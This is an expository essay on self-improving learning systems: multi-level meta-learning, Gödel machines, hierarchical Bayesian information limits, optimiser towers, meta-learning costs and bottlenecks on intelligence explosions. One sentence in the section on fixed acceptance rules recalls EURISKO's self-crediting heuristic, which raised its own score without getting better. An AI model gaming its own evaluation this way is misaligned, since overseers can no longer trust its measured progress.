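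In the first test, networks chose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward. After about 40 rounds, the method found a network that always chose the right lever. Hill climbing, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well. In a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think this suggests that selection also favoured networks that were better at improving themselves. That is possible, but self-modifications follow a pattern that random changes lack, so they may have been more useful from the start, without the networks getting any better at improving themselves.

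In a third experiment, the lever that gave a reward changed at random times. Only networks that received their reward as an input learned to switch levers. Level 1 therefore appeared without anyone writing a learning rule. The experiment did not test whether each gain made the next one larger.

The pool may help, as keeping several parents did in Lu and colleagues' evolving population, by giving networks that are better at improving themselves time to show their advantage.

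### Changing only after a proof

Selection by reward keeps whatever has worked so far, though it may have worked by luck. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The system is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. According to Schmidhuber's later summary in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the machine has axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever its designers know about its environment. It also has a utility function, which is a formula for what it should maximise, and a proof searcher, which works through possible pairs of a program and a proof.

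The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and uses it while the proof searcher runs. When the searcher proves that a program would raise utility by rewriting the machine, the machine runs that program. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher, which the machine may delete if it proves that this is best.

The proof must show that the rewrite beats the present software and that making it now is better than continuing to search for a different one. Schmidhuber derives from this a theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it can't accept a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

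This guarantee depends on accurate axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful change. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and the machine will never make those. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. This is a problem for self-improvement because the value of a better proof searcher depends on its future proofs being correct, which the machine can't establish in general.

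Schmidhuber argues in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no rewrite is provably useful and globally optimal, people won't find one either. That is fair if people also have to prove from the same axioms that a change is optimal. But people usually adopt changes because they worked when someone tried them. The student who switched from rereading to self-testing had no proof that her marks would rise.

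Search time is a separate problem. Schmidhuber's design draws on computer scientist Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of n bits about 1/2^n of the time, so shorter programs get more. Suppose the shortest program that finds the required proof is 50 bits long, about as much information as six characters of text, and would take one second to run alone. Universal search might need 2^50 seconds, or about 36 million years, to finish running it.

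Computer scientists can still call this search optimal because the delay is a constant factor that does not grow with the size of the problem, and their usual notation omits constant factors. A Gödel machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its own searcher, but it would first have to use the original slow search to find a proof that the rewrite was useful.

Given true axioms, the theorem rules out bad changes, but it doesn't determine how often the machine will find good ones or how much they will help. It would hold even for a machine that never found a rewrite. Later self-modifying systems such as STOP and Hyperagents, which rewrite code around a language model, test their changes instead of proving them useful.

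### What further levels add to a universal system

If a level-2 procedure can be any program that a computer can run, the levels above it add no new abilities. When a level-3 procedure designs a level-2 procedure, which then designs a learner, the two procedures together form one longer program that was already available at level 2. The levels collapse into one, and a higher level can change only the order in which the search tries programs.

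Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove a similar result for neural networks. A network with fixed weights and enough memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing that network's weights in its memory and updating them there. If an outside procedure such as gradient descent sets the starting values of both, self-reference doesn't expand what a network can do. Without such a procedure, self-reference is necessary because any weights the network couldn't change would have no way to get useful values.

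The order of search can still make an enormous difference. Suppose level 3 finds a new programming language in which useful programs are short, and a translator for this language takes up 30 bits. The original search could already reach all those programs by putting the translator in front of each, which makes them 30 bits longer. Universal search would then take up to 2^30 (about a billion) times as long, ignoring translation time. Level 3 may therefore cut a search of 34 years to one second without making any new program reachable.

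The number of short programs is limited, so a language that makes some programs shorter has to make others longer. The new order helps only if later problems need the kind of program it favours. It can hurt on other problems, just as the step size that suited one family of tasks made the steeper task impossible.

EURISKO also showed that putting every level in one program does not remove the extra time that higher levels take. Lenat had deliberately made no distinction between rules and rules about rules. The program later introduced one, and kept it after detecting that running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. To test a rule, the program might first have to use it to create a dozen concepts and then test those.

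### What stays fixed

Each of these designs still has parts that the system cannot change, including whatever decides which of its changes to keep.

| System | What it can change | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | heuristics and the kinds of entry that describe them | protected code, and Lenat's pruning |
| Irie and colleagues' network | the self-referential weights, while it runs | the formula for changes, and the training that sets the starting weights |
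| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks | all their own variables | the formula for changes, the reward, and the rule that runs high scorers more often |
| Gödel machine | any of its software, after a proof | the hardware, and the axioms and utility function behind the first proof |

Kirsch and Schmidhuber admit that one could call their selection rule a minimal meta-optimiser. If so, their method still has a top level, which is a very simple fixed rule.

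A fixed rule of this kind can be an advantage, because a program that can edit its own score can raise it without getting any better, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did. Brains evolved under the basic rule of natural selection, so a fixed rule does not by itself cap progress. But it does restrict which improvements the system can keep. A Gödel machine misses every improvement it cannot prove useful, and a method that selects by reward can lose improvements that take too long to increase reward.

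With self-reference, engineers no longer have to build each level by hand, but they still have to choose a rule for accepting changes, and the gain ratio q can take any value under that rule. A program might rewrite everything except the rule in every round and still have a q of one half, so its gains would soon fade. Self-reference led to exponential growth in the artificial world of Lu and colleagues because Link and Steadiness hold there by design. A real system would need some other reason for q to stay at or above 1.

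## Why each higher level has less influence on performance

One reason the gain ratio might fall is that higher levels influence performance less than lower ones. Bateson suspected something like this when he compared hierarchies of control to a truck with trailers. In 1981 the statisticians Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot proved a related theorem about how much the data can reveal about each level, for learners that reason with probabilities. The theorem does not mean that abstract knowledge is always learned last or is always worth little.

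### Beliefs about cases, kinds and kinds of kinds

Suppose a fruit grower weighs a few apples from one tree to estimate their average weight. Other trees in the orchard are informative too, because they share the same soil. If their apples average 150 grams, this tree's apples probably don't average 300. The orchard in turn resembles other orchards in the region.

A hierarchical Bayesian model arranges such beliefs in levels. "Bayesian" means that the learner expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability when data arrive, in this case the weights of single apples. Level 1 contains each tree's average. Level 2 is the orchard's average, around which the tree averages vary. Levels 3 and 4 are the averages for the region and the country.

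Learning about one tree is level 1. Learning about the orchard is level 2, because it lets the grower judge each new tree there from fewer apples. Learning about the region is level 3, because it lets the grower judge a new orchard from fewer trees.

### What data reveal about each level

*Hierarchical Models and Information Measures* (Cozzi, 2010) sets out a theorem by Goel and DeGroot, who measured what data reveal by how far they move a belief. Each of their measures takes the ratio of new to old probability for every possible value of a quantity, applies a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards), and averages the results. Goel and DeGroot proved that, whichever convex function is used, the data never move beliefs further at a higher level than at the level below. Goel later proved that two different sets of data also lead to more similar beliefs at higher levels.

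The theorem requires the levels to form a chain, with each one affecting the data only through the level below. If the grower knew the orchard's average exactly, he or she would learn nothing more about its trees from the region's average. A hailstorm that made all the region's apples lighter, whatever tree they grew on, would break this condition. The chain is also why the theorem is true, since apples provide information about the orchard only through its trees, and the trees are an imperfect guide to the orchard.

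The result also depends on how information is measured. Goel and DeGroot found measures by which data give more information about level 2 than about level 1. The fall in variance (the average squared distance from the mean) can behave this way because it depends on scale. If orchard averages differ enormously but only a tenth of the difference carries over to the trees, one apple can reduce the variance of the grower's belief about the orchard far more than that of the belief about the tree.

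### A chain with equal variation at every level

Suppose apples' weights vary around their tree's average with a variance of 1, trees' averages vary around their orchard's average with a variance of 1, and so on upwards, always following a normal distribution. If the unit is 10 grams, a typical deviation at each level is about 10 grams.

One apple's weight differs from its tree's average by one such deviation, from the orchard's by two, from the region's by three and from the country's by four. The deviations are independent, so their variances add, giving totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The information the apple's weight provides about each average is 1 divided by the total variance, or 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for levels one to four.

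Adding these amounts together would count some information twice. Cozzi shows that the information in the data about the orchard is already part of the information about its trees, so describing the same beliefs with more levels doesn't extract more information from the data.

Weighing more apples from the same tree soon adds little information about the higher levels. Ten apples provide 10 units of information about the tree but only 0.91 about the orchard. Even a million apples can't provide more than 1 unit about the orchard, because at best they determine the exact average for one tree, which is a single sample from the orchard.

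An error at a higher level also has less effect on the estimate for a single tree. Suppose the grower assumes an orchard average instead of learning it, and the assumption is wrong by 1. Trees vary around the orchard's average as much as apples vary around their tree's, so the assumption carries as much weight as one apple. With ten real apples, it is one value in eleven and shifts the estimate for the tree by 1/11. An assumed regional average is one level further from the tree, so it counts as half an apple, and the same error shifts the estimate by 1/21. An assumed national average counts as a third of an apple, and the same error shifts the estimate by 1/31.

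| Apples weighed from the tree | Shift from an error of 1 at level 2 | At level 3 | At level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/21 | 1/31 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1/201 | 1/301 |

In the top row, influence doesn't fade at higher levels. With no apples to weigh, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption, whichever level it comes from. Knowledge from higher levels therefore helps most when a task has little data of its own. With one apple, knowing the orchard's exact average halves the expected squared error, from 1 to 0.5. With ten, it reduces the error only from 0.1 to 0.091. Once the grower knows the orchard's average exactly, learning the region's average doesn't improve estimates for trees in that orchard, though it can still help in a new one.

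In this example, a wrong assumption matters less at a higher level because more variation lies between it and the tree. *Aspects of Bayesian Robustness in Hierarchical Models* (Gustafson, 1996) shows that height alone doesn't have this effect. It considers a chain of normal distributions with a fixed top, where the learner is wrong about the pattern of variation at one level, for instance by assuming a bell curve when extreme values are more common. The effect on the bottom estimate depended on how large the variation at that level was, not on how high the level was. This makes sense because a tree's average is the national average plus three deviations (region from country, orchard from region, tree from orchard), and the order in which they are added doesn't change the total.

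If regions differ greatly but the trees within each orchard are nearly alike, the assumptions about regions matter more, even though they are at a higher level. Similarly, a high level of learning could be well worth improving if good and bad choices at that level lead to very different results.

### Why abstract knowledge can come first

Learners sometimes acquire abstract knowledge before specific knowledge, which is consistent with Goel and DeGroot's theorem. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, gave a simulated learner marbles from ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, then a single black marble from a new bag. The learner estimated that 99% of the new bag's marbles were black, because it had learned at level 2 that the marbles in a bag tend to share a colour. A version that could not learn at level 2 gained nothing from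 the twenty earlier bags and estimated 75%. Kemp and colleagues used a fixed level-3 setting, chosen by hand, for the learner's initial expectations about how uniform bags would be. Changing this setting made little difference to the pattern of results.

Young children can learn in a similar way. The psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up kinds of object, in an experiment that Kemp and colleagues use as a test case. The children saw two examples of each kind, which had the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed them an unfamiliar object and asked which of three others was the same kind of thing. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, compared with 33% for guessing. Children don't normally show this preference so early. The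 trained children also came to use more object names in everyday life as a result of the training.

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, call the early arrival of abstract knowledge the "blessing of abstraction". They simulated an ideal learner that observed 50 small systems, each with four variables, and tried to infer what causes what. The learner chose among 543 possible patterns of cause and effect for each system at the lower level, and among 691 general theories of causation at the upper level. In the correct theory, some variables are interventions, which nothing else in the system influences and which each affect at most one other variable.

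In most runs the learner found the correct theory within 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the systems themselves. By about 60 observations per system, it understood them as well as a learner that had started with the correct theory. But it learned the theory very slowly when all the observations came from only five systems, and extremely slowly when no visible feature helped it to recognise interventions. The correct theory was among the 691 options from the start, so the simulation shows that a learner can quickly choose a good abstract theory, but not that it can invent one.

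The chain of apples shows why these findings are compatible with the theorem. The next table gives how much information ten apples carry, depending on where they come from. The column for trees counts only each tree's own apples.

| Source of the ten apples | About each tree | About each orchard | About the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tree | 10 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| ten trees in one orchard | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
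| ten trees in ten orchards | 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

A grower who picks one apple from each of ten trees in an orchard learns more about the orchard than about any single tree. This does not contradict Goel and DeGroot's theorem, which is about the orchard and all its trees together. The grower still learns at least as much about the ten trees as a group as about the orchard.

According to the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, pooling evidence from many cases helps learning at the abstract level, but the added randomness between that level and the data makes learning harder. Pooling helps little when the cases differ widely. If the variance between trees were 25 instead of 1, ten trees would carry information of only 0.38 about their orchard, less than the single apple carries about its own tree. In an experiment, Gershman produced both fast and slow learning of the abstract knowledge by changing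 how widely the cases varied.

Each further level also needs its own kind of variety. Level 2 needs many tasks, and level 3 needs many families of tasks. Ten thousand trees in one orchard can't raise the information about the region above 1, because together they are only one example of the region's orchards.

### Towers of optimisers

Unlike the grower, who estimates quantities that stay the same, a self-improving system changes its own procedures. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) built a stack of levels that does this while a neural network trains. A second round of gradient descent adjusts the step size instead of leaving it fixed.

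For a basic optimiser, the adjustment depends on two successive slopes of the loss. If they have the same sign, the last step stopped short of the best value, so the step size rises; if opposite signs, the step went too far, so the step size falls. In the earlier one-weight example, the first step at a step size of 0.1 changes the slope from −6 to −4.8. The product of the two slopes is 28.8. If the rule that adjusts the step size has its own step size of 0.001, it adds 0.001 × 28.8, and the network's step size rises from 0.1 to 0.1288.

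That 0.001 is a new setting, which a third optimiser can adjust, and a fourth can adjust the third's setting. Each optimiser in the stack tunes the one below, and only the top one keeps the setting a person gave it. Earlier researchers had suggested stacking optimisers, but they had worked out the adjustment formulas by hand, which becomes impractical in a tall stack. Chandra and colleagues used software that computes the slopes automatically at every level.

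They tested the method on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits in one pass through the training images. The table shows its accuracy on new images. Adam is a popular optimiser that already adapts its steps to each weight.

| Optimiser | On its own | With one tuning level added | On its own again, with the learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, starting step size 0.01 | 77.48% | 88.35% | 88.81% |
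| Adam, usual settings | 91.09% | 94.35% | 94.75% |

The added level raised accuracy by almost 11 points for plain gradient descent but by only about three for Adam, which started with better settings. Much of the larger gain therefore came from correcting a poor initial choice. The learned step size was 0.145, more than 14 times the original. A new run without the tuning level did slightly better because it used this step size from the start.

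Chandra and colleagues then built taller towers in which every optimiser began with the same step size, and varied that starting value. Each added level reduced the sensitivity of the results to the starting value roughly tenfold. After five or six levels, adding more made almost no difference. The researchers consider towers of three or four levels tall enough to be highly effective. These towers let training succeed from a wider range of starting values, but bootstrapping would also require raising the best accuracy a network can reach.

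All the towers did badly when the starting step size was above 100. Chandra and colleagues suspect that such large steps change the weights so much that the slopes become too noisy to show how to adjust the step size. When steps are too small, the weights barely move between slopes, so the slopes consistently show that the step size should rise.

A single well-designed tuning level might provide much of the benefit of a tower of levels. Wadi, Fredette and Senecal (2022), in *Read the Signs Towards Invariance to Gradient Descent's Hyperparameter Initialization*, object that earlier methods for tuning the step size, including the one that Chandra and colleagues extended, introduce new settings that also need tuning. Their method gives every weight a separate step size and adjusts it after each pass through the data. It adds 0.1 to the step size if the sign of the weight's total slope is the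 same as in the previous pass, and multiplies the step size by 0.9 if the sign has changed.

This rule made several common optimisers less sensitive to the initial step size on larger image and text tasks. It still has two fixed settings, 0.1 and 0.9. Wadi and colleagues chose these values in a preliminary experiment on one set of images and used them in all the later tests. In effect, they did the level-3 work once, by hand, and didn't need to repeat it for these tasks.

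### Settled levels and levels that cannot be learned

A level can stop contributing because its current value is already good and further work on it would change little. It can also stop because the system has no way to find a better value from its own data, even though one would help a great deal. An observer who sees only that the gains have stopped can't tell which is the cause.

The learned step size of 0.145 was close to settled for the small digit network, since removing the level that had found it did no harm. The towers that started above 100 needed a much smaller step size, but their own slopes didn't lead them to it. The grower has a similar problem. The region's average would be valuable when judging a new orchard from a few apples, but the grower can learn little about it by sampling more apples from the old orchard. The same can happen at the top of any hierarchy. According to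 *Hierarchical priors*, a guide for users of the statistics program Stan, the highest assumptions in a model often apply to only a handful of quantities just below them. These assumptions need care because the results can be too sensitive to them.

Researchers can check which problem they have by changing the level's setting by hand. If a wide range of values gives about the same performance, the setting has little effect on those tasks. If some values do much better but the system never finds them, the setting still matters but the system can't learn it.

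The distinction affects which premise of the bootstrapping argument fails. At a settled level, Steadiness fails because the level has little left to add. More data from the same tasks won't help, although a different task may unsettle the level, as the steeper loss did for the step size of 0.5. If a system can't learn a level that still matters, Loop fails there. Large gains may remain, but the system needs more varied experience or outside help to reach them. Goel and DeGroot's theorem doesn't limit the size of those gains, because it concerns how much data reveal about a level, not how much a better choice there would help. In the earlier program search example, changing the language at level 3 saved an enormous amount of time, but a system that has solved only one problem has little evidence about which language will suit the next.

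## What each added level costs in evidence and computation

To find out which programming language suits its problems, a system has to solve problems in several languages. To get better at choosing languages, it has to repeat that comparison many times. Each level learns from completed work at the level below, so the same amount of computation produces fewer results to learn from at each higher level.

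### Fifty runs at every level

Suppose training a network once takes an hour, and each higher level needs 50 results from the level below. A level-2 search for a good step size then takes 50 hours. Level 3 compares ways of searching, which requires 50 complete level-2 searches, or 2,500 hours. Level 4 requires 50 of those comparisons, which take 125,000 hours, or about 14 years on one machine.

| Learning level | What counts as one result | Results from 125,000 hours |
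|---|---|---|
| 2 | a training run | 125,000 |
| 3 | a level-2 search | 2,500 |
| 4 | a level-3 search | 50 |

Using many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Fifty results is also a small sample. Halving the error in their average would take four times as many results, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. At level 4, that would take 500,000 hours.

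### How many tasks it takes to learn a bias

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) worked out how much evidence is enough for level 2. A learner's bias here is the set of possible answers it considers. A small set lets it learn from few examples if the set contains a good answer. Baxter's learner chooses its own set by practising on related tasks, such as recognising one person's face and then another's.

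In the main example, a shared network with W weights turns each image into k features, and each task combines those features in its own way. Let m be the number of tasks and n the number of examples per task. For a fixed level of accuracy, Baxter proved that features that do well on the practice tasks will very probably do well on new tasks from the same range if:

- m is at least proportional to W, and
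- n is at least proportional to k + W/m.

A learner with 10,000 shared weights and 10 features needs 10,010 units of data to learn a single task alone. With 1,000 tasks, it needs only 20 units per task, and with 10,000 tasks, it needs 11. Once it has the features, a new task needs 10. These figures leave out the constants, which are large. Learning to learn cuts the data for a new task about a thousandfold, but the guarantee requires a number of practice tasks proportional to the 10,000 weights. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples both the data needed per task and the number of practice tasks.

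These amounts are sufficient, but fewer tasks may be enough in practice. In an experiment Baxter describes, a measure of similarity learned from examples of 400 Japanese characters also helped with 2,600 others. But with too few tasks, the learning procedure can fit the practice tasks too closely and fail on others. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common.

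A person still has to choose the range of biases available to the learner. Baxter calls this range the "hyper-bias" and thinks it is often far easier to get right than the bias itself, because the person only has to assume that useful features exist and provide a network flexible enough to find them. A system that learned its own hyper-bias would be working at level 3 and would need many ranges of tasks, such as faces, characters and spoken words. If each range required 10,000 tasks, 50 ranges would require 500,000.

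### Why more data per task cannot replace more tasks

Suppose researchers want to know how much a new learning method helps on average across a range of tasks. They test it on m tasks, with n runs on each. The true benefit varies from task to task with variance τ², and runs on the same task vary with variance σ². The variance of the researchers' estimate is then:

(τ² + σ²/n) / m

Extra runs on the same tasks shrink only σ²/n, so a variance of τ²/m remains even with unlimited runs. In the same way, a million apples from one tree left the fruit grower uncertain about the orchard. Extra tasks shrink both terms. The table shows different ways to divide 1,000 runs, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 4.

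| Tasks | Runs per task | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

If setting up a new task takes no effort, one run per task is best. If it takes as much effort as 25 runs, the best choice in this example is 10 runs per task. Baxter's argument required enough examples to learn each task well. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) extends the theory to tasks with fewer examples, so a learner can also acquire a bias from many tasks that it could not master separately.

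More tasks aren't always needed. According to *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020), if all the tasks share the same underlying features and are sufficiently diverse, the error on new tasks can fall with the total number of examples, not only with the number of tasks. For instance, if every task mixes the same three ingredients, three very different mixtures might be enough to identify them, and more data on each would make the result more precise. The formula above doesn't cover this case because the ingredients don't vary from task to task.

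### Judging a long run by its first steps

An outer loop that uses gradient descent can need thousands of updates, each requiring a complete inner run. To save computation, researchers often cut the inner runs to a few hundred steps and hope the settings they find will also suit longer training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that short runs systematically favour step sizes that are too small.

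The researchers began with an artificial problem in which the loss was steep in some directions and gentle in others, with random noise in every slope. A large step size makes useful progress in the gentle directions but causes the weights to bounce around in the steep ones. Reducing the step size stops the bouncing, which lowers the loss immediately, but progress in the gentle directions then almost stops. Choosing each step size to give the lowest loss one step later led to a final loss of 63.86. The best schedule they found for the full 250 steps kept the step size large for about 50 steps before reducing it, and reached a final loss of 4.25.

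The same thing happened with a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers tuned one schedule for the loss after 100 steps and another for the loss after 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the first schedule was more than 1,000 times that with the second, although the classification errors differed less.

Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop enough computation to optimise its short-term goal well. They warn that if a method works only because its outer loop optimises poorly, improving that loop will make training worse. Link could fail in this way, since a level-3 change that improves the level-2 search could harm learning at level 1.

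The bias doesn't matter if the real task is also short, such as learning from a few images. In theory it also disappears if the slopes have no noise or if the loss is equally steep in every direction. But when the researchers removed the noise only from the outer loop's trial steps, the outer loop chose step sizes so large that training became unstable.

### Unstable slopes and delayed credit

Longer inner runs reduce the bias but make the outer loop's slopes harder to use. For example, the outer loop adjusts the starting step size by calculating how a small change to that size would affect the final loss. The change alters the weights at the first step, and each later step enlarges or shrinks the difference in weights. Over 100 steps, a difference multiplied by 1.1 at each step grows almost 14,000-fold, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size.

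In a network, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how much each step stretches or shrinks small differences in each direction. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace the instability to these matrices. If the matrices mostly stretch differences, training becomes chaotic and tiny changes lead to very different results. The slopes then become enormous and vary so much between runs that their average is of little use. This variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

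Researchers can calculate the slope over only the last few steps, but this leaves out longer-term effects and so brings back a bias. They can also change the settings at random and compare the final losses, without calculating slopes through the run. This works better when the run is chaotic but takes many more trials when there are many settings.

Even complete runs may not show which of an improver's changes helped. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions and receive one bit of information about all of them. Comparing many businesses could eventually separate good decisions from bad ones, but the essay calls this "horrifically expensive & slow".

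A change at a higher level takes longer to affect the score, as in Lu and colleagues' evolving population, so more things can happen in the meantime that could also explain the result. A useful change may also look harmful at first. In Wu and colleagues' artificial problem, the best schedule initially reduced the loss more slowly than the short-sighted one, so an improver that chose between them after a few dozen steps could have discarded the best schedule.

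### Cheaper outer loops since 2025

Researchers have recently found a way to do level 2 with much less storage. Calculating exact slopes through training used to require storing the network's state at every step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores only some states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. For T steps, it takes 1 + log_k(T) training runs, where the user chooses k. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is five runs, with storage for roughly 40 states instead of 10,000.

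With ordinary training, the exact slopes were often infinite, so the researchers adjusted the networks, for example by making them wider and scaling down their final outputs. This lowered accuracy only slightly. They could then choose better training data for a model that links images with text, and their gain over the previous best method was about as large as that method's gain over random data. For step sizes, they only matched a search over a grid of values.

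In another test, Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 270,679 settings, one for each training example, using only a handful of examples of the target task. The results showed signs of overfitting, so although the method reduced computation, it still had too little evidence. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) also describes a way to calculate such slopes more efficiently, with up to ten times less memory and 25% less running time.

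Learned optimisers, which are trained models that replace a hand-written rule for updating weights, now take less computation to train too. *Celo* (2025) describes one that was trained on runs of up to 5,000 steps and also worked well on runs of 10,000. Its successor, Celo2 (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), took 4.5 hours to train on a graphics processor (GPU), whereas an earlier learned optimiser, VeLO, took 4,000 chip-months. Celo2 was trained on runs of at most 2,000 steps and still worked on one of 50,000. But the user has to choose its step size, the setting that short runs had distorted in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

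*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) deals with long runs more directly. Outer loops usually start every inner run with random weights, so training keeps repeating the early steps. Huang and colleagues save the network at the point where its loss was lowest and start 80% of later runs from a saved state. On its own, this made the outer loop unstable, because the errors of a learned optimiser early in its training build up over a long run. The learned optimiser therefore starts by imitating a reliable hand-designed one and gradually takes over. The procedure takes less than seven GPU-hours.

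Training runs this small make level 3 practical. Training Celo2 fifty times would take 225 GPU-hours. For now, people do much of the level-3 work. Huang and colleagues, for example, compared nine values for how often to restart from a saved state, but tested only the best three on a language model to limit computation.

### When another level pays for itself

Work on a higher level uses computation that could have gone into the task. If a project spends a fraction f of its computation on a higher level, only 1 − f remains for the task, so the higher level produces a net gain only if it makes the remaining work more than 1/(1 − f) times as fast. For example, a project that spends a fifth of its computation this way needs a speedup of more than 25%.

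Suppose a project spends a fifth of its budget on level 2, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. It gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much done as it would have without level 2. Now suppose it first spends a fifth of the budget on level 3, and then a fifth of what is left on level 2. Only 64% of the budget remains for training. Training then has to be 1.56 times as fast for the project to match one with no higher levels, and 1.875 times as fast to match the one that stopped at level 2.

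Making the level-2 search 25% more efficient would only offset the cut in level 2's share from 20% to 16% of the original budget. Level 2 would find the same 1.5-fold speed-up as before, and the project would get 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96 times as much done as it would with no higher levels. To be worth adding, level 3 has to make level 2 find a much better training method, which becomes difficult if level 2 had already found most of the available gains.

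A much smaller gain is enough to justify a higher level when it takes little compute or its results are reusable. If a project has 10,000 GPU-hours and uses 4.5 of them to train an optimiser, a speed-up of less than 0.05% recovers that time. If the optimiser serves many projects, the compute used to train it can also be divided among them. Higher levels can therefore be useful despite the compute that nested loops require, but a system that needs a new, compute-intensive search for every round of improvement has to find a large gain each time.

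### Updating all the levels together

Levels don't have to be nested, and without nesting the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels. Chandra and colleagues' towers of optimisers adjust every level during a single training run, and Lu and colleagues' population selects for several orders of change in one process. If each of levels 2 to 4 added as much computation as the training itself, the one-hour run would take four hours, compared with 125,000 for nested searches. This is a strong argument against the claim that each new level must multiply the cost.

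Much of the saving comes from acting before the full results are in, which can bring back short-horizon bias. Wu and colleagues also tried adjusting the step size during training, looking only five steps ahead. Whatever its starting value, the step size soon became so small that the network learned very slowly. A single run also covers only one task, however many levels it updates, so it provides little evidence about what would work on other tasks.

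Selection within a population can act on later results, but the population needs many members. In their forecasting experiment, Lu and colleagues used 16,384 individuals for 4,096 generations, or about 67 million evaluations. When the series followed t², the average error fell from 7.5 with one higher order to 0.77 with two and 0.56 with three. When the series was a straight line, which made the extra orders unnecessary, the error rose from 0.0004 to 0.009 and then 0.05.

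Slow feedback can also correct errors that quick feedback misses. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes companies and animals as systems with a fast inner process that plans and learns, and a slow outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, that depends on what actually happens. The inner process can pursue the wrong goal very efficiently, but the outer test eventually corrects it. A system that updates all its levels from quick estimates loses this correction unless it also waits for some complete results.

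## Ceilings and bottlenecks that better learning does not remove

Even if extra levels of learning took no computation, two kinds of limit would remain. A ceiling is the best score that any learner could reach with the data it has. A better learner reaches the ceiling sooner but can't go past it. A bottleneck is a step in the improvement cycle that learning doesn't speed up, such as running a month-long experiment or manufacturing chips, so it limits how fast a system can improve.

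Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a learner sees only the past results. Its best strategy is to bet on heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. A slow learner might need hundreds of tosses to find this strategy and a fast one only ten, but after that they score the same. A learner that could also film each throw might do much better. More informative data would therefore raise this ceiling, but better learning from the past results would not.

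Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several ceilings that self-improving AI might meet. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, would lose some unfair games and could not predict every chaotic system. Lower ceilings might come from the energy of a single star, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or training data that lack what people seldom put into words. A system might also stall before reaching any of these because of a weakness it started with.

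Some ceilings exist only on certain measures of performance. If a system goes from one mistake in a hundred tasks to one in ten thousand, the average gap between mistakes grows a hundredfold, while its accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, rises from 99% to 99.99%. Ord points out that the gap could even become infinite, which would only mean that the system always got this kind of task right.

### How one slow step limits the whole cycle

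In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how the unimproved part of a computation limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose one research cycle takes 100 days. Researchers spend 70 of them designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, and 30 waiting for the experiments to run. If AI does the 70 days' work ten times as fast, it takes seven days. The cycle then takes 37 days, so it is 2.7 times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the cycle becomes s times as fast:

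overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Speed-up of the 70 days' work | Days per cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 37 | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 30.7 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 times | 30.07 | 3.326 |
| unlimited | 30 | 3.33 |

If each tenfold speedup came from adding a level of learning, the first new level would save 63 days, the next 6.3 and the one after that 0.63. The time saved would shrink even though each level sped up the researchers' work by the same factor.

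Shortening the wait for experiments would help much more. If the researchers' work were ten times as fast and the experiments took 15 days instead of 30, the cycle would take 22 days. Speeding up the researchers' work alone could not bring it below 30 days, because the experiments would still take that long.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of each kind of work stays the same. But faster researchers may plan more carefully and run fewer experiments, so the 30 days might shrink too. One of the main disagreements about self-improving AI is how far thought can replace experiments.

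### When research returns are high enough to accelerate

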